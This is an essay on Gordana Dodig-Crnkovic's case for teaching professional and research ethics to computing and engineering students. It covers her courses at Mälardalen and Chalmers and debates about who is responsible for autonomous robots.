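# Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic on teaching professional ethics to computer scientists and engineers

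## Why Dodig-Crnkovic wants ethics taught to computing and engineering students

Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic is a professor of computer science at Mälardalen University and a professor of interaction design at Chalmers University of Technology, both in Sweden. She holds doctorates in physics and in computer science. According to CEVAST's *Gordana Dodig-Crnković*, a short biographical page, she researches computation, information and cognition, and her interest in the values behind technology led her to teach ethics to technology students. In *Research-Based Perspective in Teaching Ethics to Engineering Students* (2022), the slides of a talk in Paris, she writes that she began this teaching in 2001. She taught professional ethics to bachelor's, master's and doctoral students at Mälardalen until 2014, then research ethics and sustainable development to doctoral students at Chalmers until 2017.

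Professional ethics is the study of what members of a profession owe to other people because of their work. For computing, *Ethics and Professional Responsibility in Computing* (Loui and Miller, 2007) lists these people as clients, employers, other professionals and the public. Research ethics is the study of what researchers owe to the truth, to colleagues, to the people and animals they study, and to society. Dodig-Crnkovic teaches it using Kenneth Pimple's three questions about any piece of research, published in 2002: is it true, is it fair, and is it wise? Truth here means scientific integrity, fairness covers the treatment of colleagues, human subjects, animals and institutions, and wisdom means responsibility to society. In *Ethical Reflections on the Workforce for the Digital Transformation* (2022), slides for a meeting in Hamburg a week after the Paris talk, she adds environmental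 protection under fairness.

The lectures also separate ethics from morality. Dodig-Crnkovic uses "morality" for practice, meaning the beliefs and habits by which people try to live a good life, and "ethics" for the theory that consciously re-examines whether those beliefs are adequate. Law is another of society's normative systems. A student who obeys the law and follows workplace customs has therefore not yet done any ethics, and Dodig-Crnkovic's ideal course goes "beyond compliance", a phrase also used in the title of the Paris forum.

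### The argument of 2015

Dodig-Crnkovic set out her case in *Preparing Next Generation of Software Engineers for Future Societal Challenges and Opportunities*, a four-page paper for a 2015 workshop on social software engineering. The paper moves quickly between global warming, European research policy and Swedish classrooms. Laid out in steps, and with some help from the 2022 slides, the argument is this:

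1. Software now controls physical and social processes as well as performing calculations.
2. The people who design it make choices with moral consequences.
3. New technical capabilities open policy vacuums, situations that no existing rule covers adequately.
4. Training in abstract skills leaves graduates unprepared for such choices.
5. Ethical reflection therefore belongs in bachelor's, master's and doctoral education.

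Dodig-Crnkovic uses a paper mill to illustrate how the work software does has changed. Controlling a mill differs from calculating a mathematical function offline, "in abstracto", in complexity, dependence on context and what she calls social embeddedness. She doesn't develop the example further, but it is easy to extend. A programmer can check a function's output against its definition, but writing a mill's control program can also involve weighing speed against the effects on workers beside the machines, the river that takes the waste water and customers waiting for paper. Programmers make such choices even when they don't notice them, and no mathematical definition can tell them which choice is right.

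In Hamburg, Dodig-Crnkovic told computer scientists that engineers make choices all the time, and that sensitivity to the consequences involves moral judgement. Her students gave examples in 2018, when doctoral students in software engineering filled in a questionnaire about ethically relevant topics before a lecture. Dodig-Crnkovic reproduces their answers, which include surplus data from screening patients, which can reveal much more than anyone was looking for, and technology that could reduce the need for human employees. The students also complained that authors hide complications and that researchers almost always evaluate a system's performance in isolation. Their answers are decent evidence that design involves moral choices. The list also slightly weakens the claim that technical students are unprepared, since they wrote it before the lecture. But students who can spot a problem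 may not know what to do about it, and some of the entries are a single word long.

The term "policy vacuum" comes from the philosopher James Moor. In a 1985 passage that Dodig-Crnkovic shows to students, he observes that computers give people new choices for which policies either do not exist or seem inadequate. He considers formulating the missing policies, for both individuals and societies, a central task of computer ethics. Dodig-Crnkovic does not think this requires new moral principles, because the basic ones stay the same across medicine, law and computing. People lack experience in applying them. Monitoring at work, the subject of a 2005 paper she wrote with her student Virginia Horniak, is an example. Everyone may agree that privacy matters and that an employer may protect its network, but once staff take their laptops home, a rule for the office is no longer enough to determine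 what the employer may record.

Policy vacuums matter to the argument because engineers can't just follow the rules and leave ethics to whoever writes them when there are no rules. Engineers are also well placed to notice these gaps early. In Hamburg, Dodig-Crnkovic went so far as to say that only professionals know exactly what is in the "black boxes" of new technology. She added that philosophers have had a toolbox for ethical analysis for a very long time, and that computing people should know about it.

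Dodig-Crnkovic offers little measurement to support her claim that education falls short. She writes that programmes often train abstract skills without careful attention to context, and that they are slow to change. Her evidence is a discussion at the 2015 International Conference on Software Engineering, in a track on software engineering's place in society. Participants compared how many of their institutions taught the social aspects of software engineering, particularly ethics, and surprisingly few did. She gives no count. But people who attend such a track probably come from the departments most likely to offer these courses, so a broader survey might well have found a smaller share.

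Dodig-Crnkovic's conclusion extends to doctoral students, and she takes an extra reason for teaching ethics to future researchers from John Ziman, who asked in 1998 why scientists must become more ethically sensitive than they used to be. Academic scientists once worked largely as individuals, constrained mainly by the scrutiny of their peers. Many now work in teams across several institutions, on projects they must justify in advance to funding bodies whose members are usually not scientists, so it is no longer obvious who is responsible for what the team does. Swedish law gives another reason for teaching ethics at every level. The Higher Education Act sets targets for all courses and programmes under three headings, and Dodig-Crnkovic points out that ethics courses clearly contribute to one of them, "judgment and approach".

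### Responsible innovation, the triple helix and the T-shaped engineer

Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI), a European policy idea, extends the argument from individual engineers to the process in which they work. Dodig-Crnkovic takes her definition from René von Schomberg, who calls it "a transparent, interactive process by which societal actors and innovators become mutually responsive". Its purpose is to make innovation and its products ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. The European Union built the idea into Horizon 2020, its research funding programme at the time. In her account, RRI is new because citizens, companies and policy makers take part from the setting of goals onwards instead of judging a finished product.

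An engineer in such a process has to explain a design to outsiders while it can still change, and take their objections seriously. RRI thus defines a job that ethics teaching can prepare people for. She recognises that this support for ethics teaching is conditional, since education must follow if the vision is to become reality. The paper gives no separate argument that public involvement improves technology.

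The "triple helix" model describes universities, industry and government as interlocked partners. It holds that industry and government dealt chiefly with each other in industrial society, and that the university joins them in a knowledge society. A university that teaches in this setting can hardly treat the use of its knowledge as someone else's responsibility. The model also widens the audience for teaching, since Dodig-Crnkovic wants citizens, politicians and businesspeople, as well as engineers, to be socially aware. It has no strand for the public, which fits poorly with RRI. A page later, she describes the helix as joining research, society and industry, without government.

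The idea of the T-shaped engineer comes from the software engineering researchers Barry Boehm and Supannika Koolmanojwong Mobasser. Such an engineer knows at least one technical aspect of a system in depth and has a workable understanding of a fair number of the others. They complain that many computer science graduates are I-shaped, meaning strong in software but weak in the business, medicine or transport that the software serves. Their concern is usefulness on a project, not morals. An engineer who knows a great deal about hospitals might still use the knowledge badly, but nobody can weigh what a design will do to patients without knowing something about hospitals. The idea also gives Dodig-Crnkovic a reason that a head of department with no interest in ethics can accept. By 2022 she was describing such engineers as "broad in humanities", which asks for rather more than Boehm's wording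 does.

### Acting before the accident

Anticipating problems also requires this breadth. Dodig-Crnkovic calls present policies predominantly reactive and wants anticipation to replace them, a duty she places on organisations as well as individuals. Organisations should work through scenarios, collect experience across whole systems, and use it to prevent incidents or, failing that, lessen their effects. She cites her earlier work with Çürüklü, *Robots*, which urged people to analyse the ethical consequences of intelligent machines proactively.

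Foresight that draws on experience is hard to reconcile with the idea of a policy vacuum, which Dodig-Crnkovic describes as a situation in which nobody has experience of anything similar. Such foresight is of little help there. Engineers planning a control system that learns can base scenarios on a related case, such as an older control system, but someone must then judge whether the two are similar enough, and following a rule can't replace that judgement.

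Dodig-Crnkovic wants people to foresee the consequences of technologies, including AI. The abstract of the 2015 paper, written seven years before the release of ChatGPT, lists "possible unintended consequences of AI" alongside global warming as an existential challenge. This is only a clause, and she does not go on to describe what the consequences might be. Her 2022 slides instead list artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities across the whole range of human intellectual work, and refer the audience to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Her case for teaching ethics does not depend on these concerns about AI, because the example of the paper mill is enough to support it.

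### Can a course supply the judgement?

Even if every step of the argument is correct, we can conclude only that engineers need moral judgement, not that a course can give it to them. People also need courage, but few universities teach it. The argument needs the further premise that teaching develops moral judgement in enough students, and for long enough, to matter at work.

The ethicist Ibo van de Poel, in a talk at Chalmers in October 2015, divided what students need into six competencies, which Dodig-Crnkovic lists as moral sensibility, analysis, creativity, judgement, decision-making and argumentation. The missing premise may hold for only some of these. Analysis and argumentation look like ordinary academic skills, which students can practise on cases and a teacher can mark. Dodig-Crnkovic reports from her own courses that even predominantly technical students learned to use ethical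 concepts and to develop an ethical argument, but she has no comparable observation of the decisions they later made at work.

Dodig-Crnkovic describes Peter Bowden's 2010 account of ethics teaching as similar to her own approach. Bowden wants to give a future professional the skills and knowledge to deal with ethical problems, "should he/she wish to". A course on that plan leaves students to decide whether to use what they learn. Arguments that students need ethics teaching cannot establish whether it changes how graduates behave, which requires evidence.

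Her stress on organisations raises another difficulty, because one alert junior programmer may change nothing in a firm that rewards early delivery above everything else. Dodig-Crnkovic claims only that educating engineers is one important component of responsible innovation, so the objection does not refute her. However, the engineers she has in mind hold "shared professional goals and value systems", while her Mälardalen course cultivates moral autonomy and ethical pluralism. She does not say to what extent engineers should share goals and values. Perhaps she wants them to share the commitments of a professional code but argue freely about the theories behind it.

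### A course with "no place" in the curriculum

Few of these arguments counted for much when she began. Dodig-Crnkovic recalled in 2022 that around 2000 there was "no place" in the curriculum for yet another course and no feeling of urgency, which formed gradually with the recent huge advances in AI. A degree has a fixed number of credits, so a new compulsory course pushes out an old one. She did have official encouragement. According to *Society, Ethics and Professionalism* (2022), a draft guideline from the Association for Computing Machinery, the association's curriculum formally recognised the need to teach social and ethical issues in 1991. The international guidelines of 2001 included sixteen core hours of *Social, Ethical, and Professional Issues*, with two on professional and ethical responsibilities and two on methods such as making and evaluating ethical arguments.

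The explanation that points to AI is one teacher's recollection, and the dates complicate it. Dodig-Crnkovic's professional ethics course began in 2001 according to the slides, or in 2003 according to her 2015 account. Both dates are well before the advances she mentions, so AI can explain at most the urgency that other people came to feel. There are some signs of that urgency. Blekinge Institute of Technology, also in Sweden, has a six-credit computing course, *Digital Ethics and Sustainable Development*, that covers both AI-based and traditional software. Dodig-Crnkovic told the Hamburg meeting that Mälardalen had started an ethics course for computer science teachers.

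Meanwhile, she argued the case to several professional audiences. In 2003 she presented the social, ethical and professional issues of computing curricula to a Swedish conference on IT research, under a title that echoed the 2001 guidelines. The same year, Dodig-Crnkovic and Crnkovic (2003) argued in *Computing Curricula* that students should also be taught theory of science, so that they see computing in the context of other scientific traditions. At the 2004 E-CAP conference on computing and philosophy, in Pavia, she argued that teaching professional ethics to computer science students is important. She and Ivica Crnkovic then addressed engineering educators in *Professional Ethics in Software Engineering Curricula* (2005). A year later she presented *Professional Ethics in Computing and Intelligent Systems* (2006) to AI researchers at the Scandinavian Conference on Artificial Intelligence,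 long before AI made the subject a widespread concern.

*Professional and Ethical Issues of Software Engineering Curriculum*, which Dodig-Crnkovic wrote with Robert Feldt for a 2009 workshop on human aspects of software engineering, gives a reason for teaching ethics that does not depend on the policy vacuum. Dodig-Crnkovic and Feldt (2009) argue that societies and their economies increasingly depend on computers for critical infrastructure, and that this dependence has raised many ethical, social and legal issues. The ability to make sound ethical decisions is therefore part of an engineer's professional skill. This reasoning applies to old technology as well as new. A programmer who maintains an old, well-understood system for a power grid has obligations to the people who rely on it, and would still have them if there were no policy vacuums left in computing.

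## Planning and running the ethics courses at Mälardalen and Chalmers

Besides teaching a separate professional ethics course at Mälardalen, Dodig-Crnkovic included single ethics lectures in courses on research methodology and on computing and philosophy. In 2015 she concluded that separate courses have a considerably better and longer-lasting effect. She wrote that isolated lectures involve a lot of repetition and never reach the necessary depth.

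The repetition occurs because a lecturer who has two hours with a class new to ethics must spend much of that time explaining what it is, and the lecturer in the next course can't assume that everyone heard the explanation. But Dodig-Crnkovic offers no measurements to support her verdict, so it is an experienced teacher's opinion. It also compares a full course with a rather weak version of the alternative.

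A stronger version is "embedded ethics", in which teachers add short ethics modules to ordinary courses throughout the degree and tie them to the technical content. Ferdman and Ratti (2024), in *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students*, defend this approach by comparing ethics to a technical skill, which people acquire through practice. They imagine a computer scientist and a philosopher planning a module for a robotics course. The students design a data set for training a vehicle to avoid accidents, then look for links between the victims' ethnicity and other variables. They write a short answer on how bias in the data might produce those links, and build three predictive models that leave out race and related variables in different ways. After this exercise, students would find it hard to see ethics as outside their own subject.

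Ferdman and Ratti also point out that teachers often leave the goals of embedded modules vague, and that a few modules give students too little time to develop lasting virtues. They settle for teaching students to see a technical system from a moral and a political point of view as well. Embedding avoids the repetition Dodig-Crnkovic complains about only if someone plans the modules together, so that later ones build on earlier ones. In a department where each teacher controls one course, such planning may be harder to arrange than a new course.

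Linköping University, also in Sweden, made room for ethics in another way, by combining it with sustainability and scientific writing in one compulsory course for first-year master's students in computer science. Leifler, Lindblom and colleagues describe the course in *Teaching sustainability, ethics and scientific writing*. They call the approach integrated, but it is still a separate course. Teachers from five disciplines run it and mark different aspects of the same essay. Students play Fish Banks, a board game about overfishing, and interview students from an entrepreneurship course about the long-term effects of the IT systems they are designing. The course requires a lot of coordination, and the teachers had trouble keeping their information to students consistent.

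A separate course looks like the safer choice for a teacher starting alone, because it depends least on colleagues. Embedded modules would be a good addition once those colleagues are willing to teach them.

### Who should teach it

Dodig-Crnkovic answers this through the "uniqueness debate", the dispute over whether computing raises ethical problems of its own or only new cases of old ones. She doesn't think the question has a sharp answer. Whether a problem counts as unique depends on what one compares it with, and people class ethical problems as medical, political or environmental partly by how important they are. She also cites Herman Tavani, who argues that computer ethics issues deserve attention whether or not they are unique.

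According to Dodig-Crnkovic, the debate nonetheless led to the prevailing view that computer ethics and engineering ethics were distinct fields, founded and led by engineers and computer scientists with an interest in ethics. On this view, it was therefore appropriate for engineers and researchers to teach them. She goes further and argues that they "can and should" do so.

The inference is weak. Of the three founders she names, only Keith Miller is a computer scientist; James Moor and Tavani are philosophers. Even if engineers alone had founded the field, that would not show that an engineer today is competent to teach it. Her premise that computing raises unique problems is also hard to reconcile with her view that the basic principles are the same in medicine, law and computing, since people who have spent years studying those principles would then seem well qualified. If computing does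 raise unique problems, a philosopher needs to learn some computing before teaching the course, but it doesn't follow that a computer scientist can skip the philosophy.

Her experience is better evidence that computer scientists can teach such courses. She is a computer scientist who built and taught two of them, and she reports that it takes an initial effort but can be done properly. Her Hamburg remarks about the professionals' "black boxes" and the philosophers' toolbox are more useful on whether computer scientists should teach them. They suggest that professionals and philosophers need each other, which is how Beth and Tom work.

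Philosophers and engineers also have typical faults as ethics teachers. Ferdman and Ratti admit that philosophers are tempted to teach theory when they should be setting exercises, and Leifler and colleagues add that ethics teachers can assume students will find moral theories rewarding in themselves. Engineers may expect a moral dilemma to have an accepted range of solutions, as engineering problems usually do.

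Swedish universities differ in who teaches research ethics. According to Uppsala University's *Compulsory course in research ethics*, doctoral students in science and technology can choose between a course from the Department of Information Technology and one from CRB, the university's centre for research ethics and bioethics. The two courses overlap substantially. At Lund University's engineering faculty, LTH, a senior lecturer in medical ethics leads the compulsory course, according to the faculty's *Research Ethics*.

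### The Mälardalen course

Professional Ethics in Science and Engineering (course code CD5590) carried 7.5 credits, or five weeks of full-time study. Dodig-Crnkovic based its outline on similar courses at universities around the world. Her slides include one timetable, with 15 sessions of 105 minutes each between 3 November and 15 December. The timetable gives no year, but the weekdays match 2003, and one guest lecture refers to a publication from that year. Her accounts give different dates for the start of the course, so the timetable may be from the first run or a later one.

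| Session | Topic | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction; identifying moral issues | Lecture |
| 2 | Analysing ethical arguments; relativism, absolutism and pluralism | Lecture |
| 3 | Conscience, egoism, duty and respect | Lecture |
| 4 | Consequences, rights and justice | Lecture |
| 5 | Character; ethics and gender | Lecture |
| 6 | Professional responsibility, codes of ethics and whistleblowing | Student cases |
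| 7 | Environmental ethics | Student cases |
| 8 | AI and ethics | Guest lecture |
| 9 | Nursing and medical ethics | Guest lecture |
| 10 | Privacy and civil liberties | Student cases |
| 11 | Nuclear non-proliferation | Guest lecture |
| 12 | Risk and the precautionary principle | Student cases |
| 13 | Intellectual property | Student cases |
| 14 | Computer games and entertainment | Student cases |
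| 15 | Wrap-up | Whole class |

The first five sessions cover the theory. Students learn about duty ethics, which is based on rules one could want everyone to follow; utilitarianism, which bases the rightness of an action on the happiness it produces; and virtue ethics, which focuses on a person's character. Dodig-Crnkovic presents several theories because she wants students to practise ethical pluralism and moral autonomy, which would be difficult if she taught them one theory as the correct one.

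This order has a drawback, because a third of the course passes before students present a case. Leifler and colleagues recommend starting from a practical engineering problem, such as bias in software, and introducing theory when students see that they need it. A teacher could keep Dodig-Crnkovic's order and still open the first session with a case. If the teacher has less time, the four principles that Ferdman and Ratti take from medical ethics may work better: respect people's autonomy, avoid harm, do good and be just. Students without philosophical training can apply these to a technical task almost at once, though they will soon find that the principles conflict.

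From session 6 onwards, students led much of the work. Two or three of them presented case studies at each of six sessions. The timetable also labels these sessions "beehives", apparently after the Swedish name for short discussions in small groups. It lists 14 student presenters, so a course with 100 students could not copy this format in six sessions.

The session on professional responsibility covered codes of ethics and whistleblowing, the disclosure of wrongdoing at one's own workplace. In 2015 Dodig-Crnkovic wrote that the codes her students discussed included those of the engineering association IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery. Ferdman and Ratti warn that students who treat a code as a set of rules start looking for loopholes, and that no set of rules covers every situation. They recommend reading a code as a record of what a profession cares about. The later session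 on risk covered the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have full proof of it.

The guest lecturers were Peter Funk on AI, Kersti Malmsten on nursing and medicine, and Monika Eiborn on nuclear non-proliferation. Medicine and nuclear technology have had professional and international rules for decades, so lectures on them could show computing students what a field looks like once people have begun to fill its policy vacuums.

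Classes took about 26 hours, a small part of five weeks' work. Much of the rest presumably went into the assessed writing. Students kept class notes with their own reflections on each lecture, and wrote a research paper on an ethical topic as a take-home examination. Dodig-Crnkovic asked them to aim the paper at a conference or journal. They also presented a topic, led its discussion, and gave their papers at a mini-conference in class. Other teachers could easily adopt the notes, which let a teacher see each week which students are thinking about the lectures rather than just attending them.

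### The Chalmers course

At Chalmers, Dodig-Crnkovic had much less time. Research Ethics and Sustainable Development, course code GFOK025, gave doctoral students 3 credits, which Chalmers' *Rules of procedure for doctoral programme* (2025) equate with two weeks of work. In 2015 it was compulsory for every doctoral student at the university. Dodig-Crnkovic lays out the five days as follows:

1. Introductory teaching on ethics, by Dodig-Crnkovic, and on sustainable development, by a colleague.
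2. Research policy, publishing ethics and the societal aspects of technology, partly with guest lecturers.
3. Peer review of the students' essays in small groups.
4. Group meetings to prepare the mini-conference.
5. The mini-conference, with a short "lightning talk" by each student, joint conclusions from each group and a class discussion.

The essay connected the parts of the course. Each student described the ethical and sustainability aspects of their own doctoral project, using interviews with at least two stakeholders (people who affect the project or are affected by it). The teachers supplied a list of possible ethical concerns and instructions for analysing stakeholders. The groups then compared the essays, looking for patterns and possible improvements. Students could write the essay to fit into their thesis later.

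Dodig-Crnkovic's diagram of the stakeholders in an academic project includes supervisors, the research group, funding bodies, professional societies, family and friends, society at large, and nature. Some of these are much easier to interview than others, and as she words the requirement, a student could meet it by talking to a supervisor and a colleague at the next desk. A teacher who borrows the assignment might require at least one interviewee from outside the university, preferably someone with a reason to dislike the project.

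In an earlier version of the course, groups discussed general topics such as diversity, equity and publishing ethics, without such an essay at the centre. Dodig-Crnkovic changed this because students showed much more interest when they began with their own work and then related it critically to their colleagues' research. This is again a teacher's observation, and interest is not the same as good judgement. A plausible reason for the difference is that students can easily agree with everyone in a general discussion of equity, whereas a doctoral student knows the details of their own project, can change some of them, and will have to defend the result.

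When students write about their own projects, the essay risks becoming a defence of the work. Peer review helps because the reviewers have no stake in the project. The method also requires students to have a project to write about. The recommended time to take the successor course is the second or third year of doctoral study, when students better understand the setting of their research.

As of 2026, GFOK025 no longer runs. GFOK105 replaced it on 1 January 2018, according to Chalmers' undated course page, *Sustainable development*. Further down, the page gives the year as 2015, which conflicts with Dodig-Crnkovic's account of teaching the old course until 2017. The new course was also worth 3 credits, and doctoral students had to complete it for the licentiate, a Swedish degree that takes about two years and can be a step towards the doctorate.

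Chalmers also had a separate research ethics course, and its *Research Ethics in Science and Technology GFOK130* lists dates for the course in 2018 and 2019. Chalmers' *Updates from the GTS coordination team* (2020) announced a pause in the course because it had met neither the doctoral students' expectations nor the organisers'.

GFOK105 was still running in late 2025. Its syllabus for that autumn, Chalmers' *Sustainable development* (2025), requires students to participate actively in four sessions, write a reflective essay and give two rounds of written feedback on other students' essays. The course therefore still includes the individual essay and peer review, but no longer requires stakeholder interviews or a mini-conference.

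It is less clear whether GFOK105 is still compulsory in 2026. Chalmers' *About doctoral studies* requires 7.5 credits from a programme of generic skills that includes research ethics, but does not name the compulsory courses. The 2025 rules leave that list to a separate qualifications framework.

### From a course essay to a journal

Daniel Kade, an industrial doctoral student, took Dodig-Crnkovic's professional ethics course while doing technical research on motion capture, the recording of an actor's movements to animate a digital character. The course required a research paper on an ethical topic, and Kade wrote about the ethics of motion capture. By September 2015, according to Dodig-Crnkovic, the article had become a chapter of Kade's thesis. She also lists *Ethics of Virtual Reality Applications in Computer Game Production* among the papers that grew out of her students' course essays.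 The 14-page paper, dated 2015, appeared in the journal *Philosophies* with Kade as sole author.

The topic suits the method. Someone who builds virtual reality tools for a motion capture studio could ask, for example, whether a headset makes actors ill or puts them in danger, whether they are free to refuse it, and who may reuse their recorded movements. A philosopher could ask the same questions, but the person who builds the tool can see which of the problems a change of design would remove.

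Kade's example also shows why a busy doctoral student might take the assignment seriously, since the same work counted towards course credits and became both a thesis chapter and a publication. A teacher can offer many students the credits and the chapter by agreeing with supervisors in advance that the essay may go into the thesis. Publication is less predictable, and a course that required it of everyone would probably produce some papers with very little substance.

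### Preaching, and what students disclose

Dodig-Crnkovic advises other teachers first to make ethics relevant to the students' own context, and she wants students to learn approaches they can apply elsewhere. She also warns teachers against preaching and against being a *besserwisser*, or know-all, and asks them to use their authority "with utmost care". She tells them that ethics is about being as good as one reasonably can within the limits of human cognition, and doesn't require perfection.

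Humility is harder to practise when the teacher also decides who passes, because students soon learn which opinions please an examiner. One remedy is to mark the argument, not the conclusion, by asking whether the student understood the technology, considered the people affected and answered the best objection. A student who defends workplace surveillance could then earn a better mark than one who condemns it lazily. A teacher can respect different positions, another of Dodig-Crnkovic's principles, without treating every argument for them as equally good.

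Her own picture of the ideal course does not fully fit this advice. She compares it to the Renaissance studio where the young Leonardo da Vinci learned from Andrea del Verrocchio. The comparison suits learning by doing real work alongside an experienced person. However, in the description she quotes, the master lets his best pupils complete works he had already conceived and sketched, which is a poor model for moral autonomy.

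Discussion of a concrete topic can also stay abstract. In Hamburg, Dodig-Crnkovic divided ethical decision-making into recognising the moral issue, evaluating the alternatives from several moral points of view, deciding, acting, and looking back on the action. A seminar can easily stop after the second step, when students have listed considerations but not committed to a decision. Asking them what they would change in their project on Monday requires them to decide, and those with a current project can then act on the decision.

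Because of this closeness to real work, students in a course on academic integrity may describe questionable behaviour by their supervisors, on the understanding that the discussion is confidential. Dodig-Crnkovic asked the Hamburg audience whether the teacher should report, for example, a supervisor's abuse of power, but her slides do not include an answer.

A teacher has serious reasons to report the abuse. It may continue, other students may be at risk, and a teacher who has just lectured on whistleblowing looks foolish keeping quiet. But a supervisor may have only a few doctoral students, so even an anonymous report can reveal which student spoke up, and that student then bears the consequences of the teacher's decision. Once later classes hear of the report, they will also say less.

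Formal procedures only partly help. Under the 2025 rules, Chalmers must grant a change of supervisor, or an equivalent measure, to a doctoral student who has grounds for one. The student applies in writing to the vice head of department and can appeal to the vice president within three weeks. The supervisor has the right to comment before the decision, so the student can't apply in secret. Doctoral students also have an ombudsman, whom Chalmers describes as neutral and independent, and who is probably a better first contact for someone who is afraid.

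The most defensible practice is probably to set the limits of confidentiality before anyone discloses anything. The teacher can check what the law and the university require of staff who learn of abuse, then explain at the first session what will be kept confidential and what will not. If a student then describes a supervisor's misconduct, the teacher can talk to the student privately, explain the options and offer to go along. The teacher would report against the student's wishes only if the law requires it or someone is in serious danger. This still leaves hard cases, such as a student who refuses all help while a newer student joins the same research group.

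## What engineers answer for when machines act on their own

At Chalmers, Dodig-Crnkovic's doctoral students wrote about the ethical aspects of their own projects. This is harder when the project is a machine that keeps learning after its designers finish it, because nobody can predict everything it will do. In *Robots: ethical by design* (online 2011, print 2012), Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü asked who is responsible for what such a machine does.

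Engineers' responsibility for machines that act on their own is a question for both engineering ethics, which concerns the conduct of the people who make machines, and machine ethics, which concerns building ethical behaviour into the machines. The article defends machine ethics without giving up engineering ethics. People design any ethical rules a machine follows, so they are responsible for those rules as they are for the rest of the design.

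### Responsibility without blame

Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü begin by arguing that only very simple machines essentially do what people have programmed them to do, though many people believe this of intelligent machines too. Their group had built a robot that takes spoken commands and interprets its surroundings through a camera above its gripper. Industrial robots have usually worked behind fences, but the authors expect future ones to move among people and sometimes even to lead a team. A fence protects workers whatever the robot does, but without one their safety depends partly on how the robot behaves in situations its designers never considered.

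On the classical view, such a robot still cannot be responsible for anything. A responsible agent must have caused the event and had the right mental state, such as an intention. It must also be a suitable target for praise or blame. A robot can cause an injury, but defenders of this view say it has no intentions and blame means nothing to it.

The authors reply that we also infer other people's intentions from their behaviour, and that we can see less of what happens inside a mind than inside a computer. They add that designers could make praise and blame meaningful for a machine, perhaps through synthetic emotions. Neither reply is very convincing. Behaviour is better evidence of intention in a creature built like us than in a machine designed to behave like us. A machine can also correct its errors without regretting them, as a thermostat does.

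But the argument does not depend on these replies, because the authors later use "responsibility" in a different sense. Following the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Peter Strawson, they treat it as a role that a group assigns to encourage good behaviour and discourage bad. Dodig-Crnkovic had already defended this pragmatic view with Daniel Persson in *Sharing moral responsibility with robots* (2008). On this view, any agent that can perform a task and assess the outcome can hold functional responsibility, whether or not it is conscious or deserves blame. Functional responsibility is a role within a system that helps the system work safely.

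Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü want to apply "responsibility" to robots only in a limited sense. Michael Davis distinguishes nine senses of the word, and they say in a footnote that they mean a domain of tasks, the things one is supposed to do. In this sense, a car can be responsible for keeping its distance as a night guard is responsible for a gate. If the gate is left open, we can also ask whether the guard was careless, but calling the car functionally responsible doesn't imply that we can ask the same about it.

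It also comes in degrees. A stock-trading program needs the norms of its trade, such as not cheating its customers, but not the rest of human morality. Designers, manufacturers, maintenance staff and users keep their own responsibilities. The authors cite a rule, drafted by a committee led by Keith Miller, that people who design, develop or deploy a computing artefact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with anyone who knowingly uses the artefact as part of a socio-technical system, meaning the technology and the people, organisations and rules around it.

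### Will people blame the machine?

One worry is that engineers will say "the robot did it". A related worry is that when many people share responsibility, nobody will end up responsible. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) lists distributed responsibility among the challenges to real accountability and connects it with the "problem of many hands".

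Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü write that a machine's responsibility "can by no means reduce the responsibility of engineers". Their model for sharing responsibility is the high reliability organisation, found in aviation, healthcare and nuclear power, which does dangerous work with few accidents. It relies first on design that removes hazards, and second on a safety culture in which staff report errors openly and managers ask what went wrong before they ask who did it. The organisation then changes its procedures so the error doesn't happen again, and punishes people only for egregious conduct. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü treat a faulty robot in the same way, arguing that if reprogramming makes the system safe, nobody needs to invent a robot that can suffer punishment.

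This is a good answer to the demand for punishable machines, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about blame, because it states what people ought to do and the worry is a prediction about what they will do. An engineer can agree that humans remain responsible and still blame the software when questioned by a lawyer.

The model also depends on conditions that many technology companies don't meet. Airlines and nuclear plants work under regulators who can ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor. A start-up that copies their gentle treatment of error without the outside inspection may just end up punishing nobody. The model has limits even in regulated industries, and the authors mention the Fukushima disaster as a reason to think about rare catastrophes in an industry that is normally very reliable.

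They also consider the objection that punishment compensates for harm. They answer that so many people contribute to a modern system that it is generally impossible to blame one of them. But a manufacturer can compensate an injured worker without anyone first proving which programmer made the mistake. The scheme lacks a rule for dividing the human part of the responsibility before an accident. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* takes a more useful approach. It recommends developing artificial agents so that humans can be responsible for them, which includes deciding which tasks to assign to people and which responsibilities to give the operators.

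### Johnson and Miller on the designer's part

Deborah Johnson defends a version of the classical view. Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), lists five conditions for an action that we can judge morally:

1. An agent has an internal state, including beliefs, desires and an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly.
3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The event has an effect.
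5. The effect falls on someone who can be harmed or helped.

She accepts that computers can plausibly meet the last four conditions. They fail the first because intending to act comes from freedom, and we cannot know whether a computer's unpredictability is anything like human freedom. She admits that human freedom is also somewhat mysterious, which makes it an uneasy basis for the argument.

Her account of designers doesn't depend on it, though. She imagines a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Neither the designers nor the soldiers who laid it intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. She then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm and learns better methods. Eventually its designer and user may not know exactly how it works. Johnson says that this "makes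 no difference", because releasing such a program is risky and people should be careful about what they put into the world.

Miller reached a similar conclusion in *The ethics of designing artificial agents* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2008). The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders had set out conditions for calling an artificial agent a moral agent. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf argue against them that even if an agent that can learn meets those conditions, its designer "retains strong moral responsibility".

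Johnson's disagreement with Dodig-Crnkovic is therefore smaller than it looks. Johnson, Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü all hold designers responsible for machines that learn, and Johnson also places computers within socio-technical systems. She calls computers "moral entities", which matter morally without being moral agents, while Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü allow them a degree of moral responsibility. Johnson's wording seems safer for public use. A company spokesman could easily misuse the sentence "the robot was responsible for checking the door", even if an engineer means only that checking the door was the robot's task.

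There is still a good practical argument for machine ethics. Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2025), in *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, defend "AI ethical by design" partly because AI may work too fast and at too large a scale for people to supervise. If a person can't check each decision in time, some of the checks have to be built into the machine. Johnson could accept this argument without calling the machine responsible.

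### How much do the professionals know?

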